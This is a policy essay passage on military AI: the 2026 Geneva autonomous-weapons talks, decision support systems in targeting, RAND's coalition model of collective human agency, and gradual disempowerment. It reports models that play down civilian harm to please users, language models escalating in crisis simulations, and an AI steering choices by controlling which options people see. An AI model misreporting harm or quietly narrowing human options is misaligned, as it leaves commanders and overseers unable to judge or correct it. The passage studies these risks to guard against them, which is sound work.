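Hardly anything meets this definition. Morgan and colleagues note that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system would fall outside it even in its most automatic mode, since the crew can still switch it off. A drone that nobody can recall would also fall outside it, unless the drone learned to behave unpredictably. The drone that destroyed the flour lorries would not meet it either, because it attacked only what it had classed as a military target. No competent general would want a weapon with all five features, so China could ban such weapons without giving up anything useful. Morgan and colleagues questioned whether its humanitarian concern was genuine.

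They still thought the United States might gain by supporting the ban. American negotiators could try to broaden it by dropping the requirement that the weapon learn. China had also complained that national legal reviews were too inconsistent to rely on, and the United States could use that complaint to press for a proper review process in China. Even a weak ban would hold China to a commitment that other states could later build on.

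It is uncertain whether China would comply. After signing the protocol against blinding lasers, it stopped producing a laser designed to blind people permanently, though it has since developed others that reportedly blind people only temporarily. It never signed the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and openly makes both. Morgan and colleagues take this as a sign that treaties restrain China to some degree. But governments may sign treaties about weapons they can do without, in which case signing explains little of their restraint. Morgan and colleagues admit they cannot tell what China would have done without the treaties.

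### Sharing test standards

Both the essay and the 2020 report propose *confidence-building measures*, steps rival states take to lower the risk of accident or misreading. In the essay, Boudreaux suggested common standards for testing weapons and more openness about how states review them. Morgan and colleagues proposed the same two measures in the report, along with cooperation to keep the technology from terrorists and a joint political declaration. They had modest hopes for a declaration, which governments can easily make and abandon.

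Neither text explains how rivals would share a testing standard. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agree that no attack drone enters service until it has completed a thousand trials, some with its radio link jammed and some on roads with mixed traffic. A drone fails if it picks the wrong target more than five times. Each government tells the other what the trials consist of, which office signs off the results, and which types of drone have passed. Each withholds the software, the training images and the details of each failure, because knowing which scenes confuse a drone would help an enemy confuse it.

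Each side would benefit even if it distrusted the other. An American officer who wanted more time for testing could answer colleagues who claimed that China didn't bother to test. Leaders would also learn from the trials how often their own drones fail, which might persuade them that skipping tests isn't worth the risk. And if a drone hit the wrong target, a government that blamed a malfunction would be easier to believe.

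But neither government could check whether the other had run the trials, and a software update a week later could make the results worthless. Such measures are generally hard to verify. CNAS (2024), a Washington defence think tank, found that few had succeeded, but saw promise in verifiable measures based on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft. A rule about how close a drone may fly to a crewed aircraft is easy to verify because the pilot can see the drone, but complying with it doesn't show whether the drone can recognise a lorry.

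### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

By the UN CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. In 2018, 26 states had wanted a ban, and although that is a different measure, support for binding rules had clearly grown. Fifty states asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United States largely preferred to let each country set its own controls.

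Majority support was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

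Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, holds Russia and the United States responsible. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept.

The 2020 forecast that no treaty was near has proved largely accurate. The doubts about China are harder to settle. It was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, but it risked little by doing so while Russia was ready to block one. Russia's conduct is evidence against the hope that shared dangers will lead rivals to negotiate. It does not refute Boudreaux, who proposed confidence-building measures rather than a treaty, and governments that reject new law could still exchange testing standards.

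The talks between the United States and China are closer to what he had in mind. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once one has begun. An incident channel mainly limits the harm. If a faulty American drone hit a Chinese patrol boat, a quick call might prevent retaliation, provided Chinese leaders believed the explanation. They would have more reason to believe it if the two countries had already shared their testing standards.

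Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In Geneva, US delegates mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny.

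The term "involved" is as vague as "in the loop". Unless the two governments define it in writing, neither can show that the other has broken the agreement.

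## Human judgment when AI shapes the decision

A promise that people will be involved in every military decision leaves open how much of the work software may do before the decision reaches them. Morgan and colleagues address this with a distinction common among AI researchers. *Autonomy in motion* covers machines that act in the physical world, such as a LAWS searching for targets, while *autonomy at rest* covers software that works only on data, such as a program that sorts intelligence. They warn that software of the second kind may not be safer, even though it can't fire anything, because people act on what it produces.

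Their example is a strike on the wrong target after software has processed the intelligence. The flour lorries can supply the details, this time with a crewed aircraft instead of a drone:

1. Software searches a day's satellite images and intercepted calls, and labels four lorries as probable ammunition carriers.
2. An analyst copies the label into a summary.
3. A staff officer merges the summary with two others and drops the word "probable" to save space.
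4. The commander reads that an ammunition convoy is on the northern road, and orders a strike.
5. A pilot destroys the lorries.

One person approved this attack and another carried it out, so there was a human in the loop. But the commander thought an analyst had made the identification and had no reason to ask how well the software tells lorries apart. Morgan and colleagues point out that decision-makers in a hierarchy may not know that software shaped the recommendations they receive from subordinates. They call the outcome "humans-in-motion".

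The commander could also misjudge how much evidence there is. If all three summaries relied on the same software, they would seem to confirm one another even though there had been only one identification.

### Decision support systems

If staff had to mark whatever came from software, commanders would at least know to be careful with it. But commanders now often know they are using AI, because they use it through a *decision support system*, which analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Some of the experts interviewed for the 2020 report hoped that such systems would identify enemy moves that planners had missed, or warn of blunders as chess programs do. Software used this way gives people more options, but a system that ranks targets also takes some away, because nobody has time to look at everything it ranked low.

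*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a targeting system might work. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

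The people in this example make a real and difficult choice, but the software selected the targets and strike plans they choose from. They also rely on its estimate of how many civilians would be harmed.

US forces have used decision support systems in operations, most recently in Iran, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They add that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this to the mistaken assumption that a system preserves human judgment if it only advises.

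Morgan and colleagues' doubts about the value of faster decisions also apply here, because checking takes time. In a hypothetical case, software lists 80 targets in an eight-hour shift, and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one against the original images and intercepts. One officer can check 24. The other 56 must either wait, which gives up the speed, or go ahead unchecked. Four officers could check them all, but saving staff was one of the benefits the experts expected from military AI.

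Officers short of time are also likely to trust the system too much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this especially where software merges several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, because that leaves no intermediate results to question. Morgan and colleagues add that the tendency is stronger when operators can't find out why a system produced its answer.

The evidence on how these systems fail comes mostly from experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list technical faults that researchers have observed in laboratories and that could plausibly occur in war, including models that play down civilian harm because that is what their users want to hear. They also cite simulated nuclear crises in which language models under time pressure tended strongly to escalate. RAND's page on *AI as Strategist* describes experiments in which even models aware of the risk of escalation could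 be drawn into spirals of move and countermove. It warns that human decision-makers might become "helpless observers", but calls the evidence anecdotal because it comes from few scenarios and models.

### From the 2024 panel to a formal model

In the 2020 report, Boudreaux and his six co-authors warned that a race to build military AI could threaten "the ability of humans to exercise agency over military AI systems". Speaking for himself at the 2024 RAND panel, he raised a similar concern that extended well beyond weapons. He described a "slow-moving catastrophe" that would diminish "the institutions and agency we need to live meaningful lives", according to RAND's newsletter.

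He regarded this as an existential risk even if nobody died, because he thought people could survive and still lose meaningful activity and their connection to one another, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Two other panellists, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra, did not think AI was currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to humanity's past resilience.

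That disagreement is hard to settle without a way to tell whether people are losing control and when they could no longer regain it. Moon and Boudreaux try to provide one in their April 2026 report on *collective human agency*, the capacity of people to shape outcomes together through their decisions. This is narrower than Boudreaux's concern in 2024, since people could keep control of every decision and still lead empty lives, but researchers can try to measure it.

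### Counting coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of participants whose agreement settles the group's choice. A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any member leaves.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the sets of participants that have the power to decide. They would also track the size of the minimal coalitions and how many of their members are people and how many are AIs.

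Suppose, in an example not taken from their report, that five officers vote by majority on whether to approve a strike. Any three who agree can decide the vote, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Four who agree can also decide it, but they are not a minimal coalition because one could leave without changing the result.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms by which people could lose control. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. If two of the five officers leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size from three members to two.

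In *AI enfranchisement*, AIs gain decision-making power of their own. Replacing officers with AIs combines both mechanisms. The group still has five members and ten minimal coalitions of three, but their composition changes:

| AIs among the five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
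| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AIs, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, but the three officers still win whenever they agree, and the AIs can't win without at least one of them. The third replacement matters most because the AIs, and no longer the people, can then settle the question by themselves, even though the number of all-human coalitions falls only from one to zero. That number is therefore useful as an early warning but a poor measure of how much control people have left.

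The remaining mechanism is *agenda control*, in which an AI has no vote but shapes which options people see. Suppose the original five officers would all rank four options in the same order: keep watching the convoy, block the road, strike at night, strike now. An AI chooses which two they see. If it shows them only the two strikes, they vote unanimously to strike at night, their third choice. By choosing the right pair, the AI can bring about any option except the one they all like least.

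Counting voters wouldn't reveal any of this, since there are still five officers and ten all-human minimal coalitions. In RAND's June 2026 interview, Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

The model can represent the change if the AI is counted as a participant. To guarantee that a particular option wins, the AI must show it and three officers must vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the AI and three officers, so the AI has a veto over every option. This analysis works only if the person doing it knows that an AI chose the options, and the commander who ordered the strike on the lorries did not know that. The AI would lose its veto if the officers could see all four options whenever they asked.

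### Testing the end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition contains a minimal one, so if there is only one minimal coalition, nobody outside it can affect any outcome. If its members are all AIs, people have no say in anything, including whether to give them a say again. Boudreaux made this last point in the interview and gave two more reasons the loss might be permanent. People might no longer have the skills to take over, and AIs built into many institutions would be costly to remove.

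But a single minimal coalition can also exist when nobody has lost any control to AI. If the five officers have to be unanimous, the only minimal coalition is all five, and each has a veto. The consensus rule of the UN CCW likewise makes all its members a single minimal coalition, which frustrates supporters of a treaty but isn't caused by AI.

A human dictator is a different case because everyone else has lost their say to a person. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, defines a dictator as the only member of a decisive coalition of one.

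The end state is therefore a sign of lost human agency only when considered together with the coalition's composition, which Moon and Boudreaux also propose to measure. Coalitions of both humans and AIs are harder to interpret. If one officer and four AIs have to be unanimous, the officer can block any strike but needs the consent of all four AIs to change anything, including to return to human control.

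The RAND model is difficult to apply to military command, which is formally close to dictatorship. If one commander has the authority to order a strike, there is one minimal coalition with one human member, both before and after the staff start using AI. In *When the Machine Decides* (The Washington Stand, 2026), the retired army officer Robert Maginnis discusses the model and counts a bank loan decided by an algorithm as disenfranchisement "even if a human signature still appears on the form". That is a sensible way to understand the worry, but a count based on formal authority would still include the person who signs.

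To know who is decisive, we would have to know whether the commander would have given a different order if the software had recommended something else. Nobody can observe that in a single case, but an experiment can measure it across many. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data and asked them to recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also published the study.

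The analysts had to make four decisions about how to do the analysis and then a final recommendation. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

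The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The agent thus seems to have influenced the result mostly through those earlier decisions, much as the software did in the example of the lorries.

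More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Asking commanders whether AI influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it did.

Both options were designed to be reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts were also civilians, and military officers might defer less when lives are at stake, or more when they have only minutes to decide. Armed forces could test this by varying the software's recommendations during exercises and recording how often the orders change.

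### Audits, minimums and reversibility

In the interview, Boudreaux suggested watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He cared more about the trend than any single figure. An override rate alone is ambiguous, since officers who reject 2 percent of recommendations may have excellent software or may be approving whatever appears on the screen. Planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch would show which explanation is right.

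Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to test the staff as well as the model. Four officers with 20 minutes for each target might use a system well, while one officer with the same system and 80 targets would approve most of them without review.

Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, including the military. They don't want one figure for every field, and the kind of minimum matters as much as the number. Requiring every decisive coalition to include a person would stop AIs from ordering an attack by themselves, but the officer with four AI colleagues still couldn't act without AI support. A different rule would be needed to let people form a decisive coalition without AIs. Neither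 rule would prevent agenda control unless it also covered the person or AI that selects the options.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose more specific rules for targeting. The Pentagon would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, and would require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. It would also keep readable records of the software's reasoning, though these help only if they reflect what actually produced the recommendation. These rules would have given someone a chance to trace the lorries' label back to the software. But carefully reviewing every target limits how many a force can strike, and commanders who are losing a battle will resent that limit.

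The RAND report's last proposal is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. A headquarters might switch its software off for a week of an exercise and have the staff build a target list from the original intelligence. If they couldn't, their authority to switch the software off in wartime would be of little use.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of expertise also matters for oversight. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less but more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. This was a small study of one civilian task. Still, if checking depends on expertise, armed forces that let their analysts'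 skills decline will become worse at both supervising the software and working without it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also argue that humanity could lose control through many small steps, without any AI seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

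They say more than Moon and Boudreaux about why people would keep giving up control. Competition rewards whoever replaces people with cheaper and faster AI, and those who refuse fall behind. Losses of control also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

Counting coalitions largely leaves out the influence people have because others need their work. An analyst who watches drone footage has no vote on a strike, but can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Google's employees had no vote on Project Maven either, and the company still withdrew. If software replaces the analyst, every minimal coalition stays the same, but the commander no longer depends on someone who might refuse to help.

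Competition also makes the remedies harder to sustain. An army that keeps four officers checking targets may fear losing to one that keeps none. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call for a global security architecture that maintains enough stability among competing powers in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper with Boudreaux as third author. An army could more easily maintain minimum human participation if its rivals accepted it too, but verifying that they complied would be as hard as telling whether a person approved an interceptor's launch.
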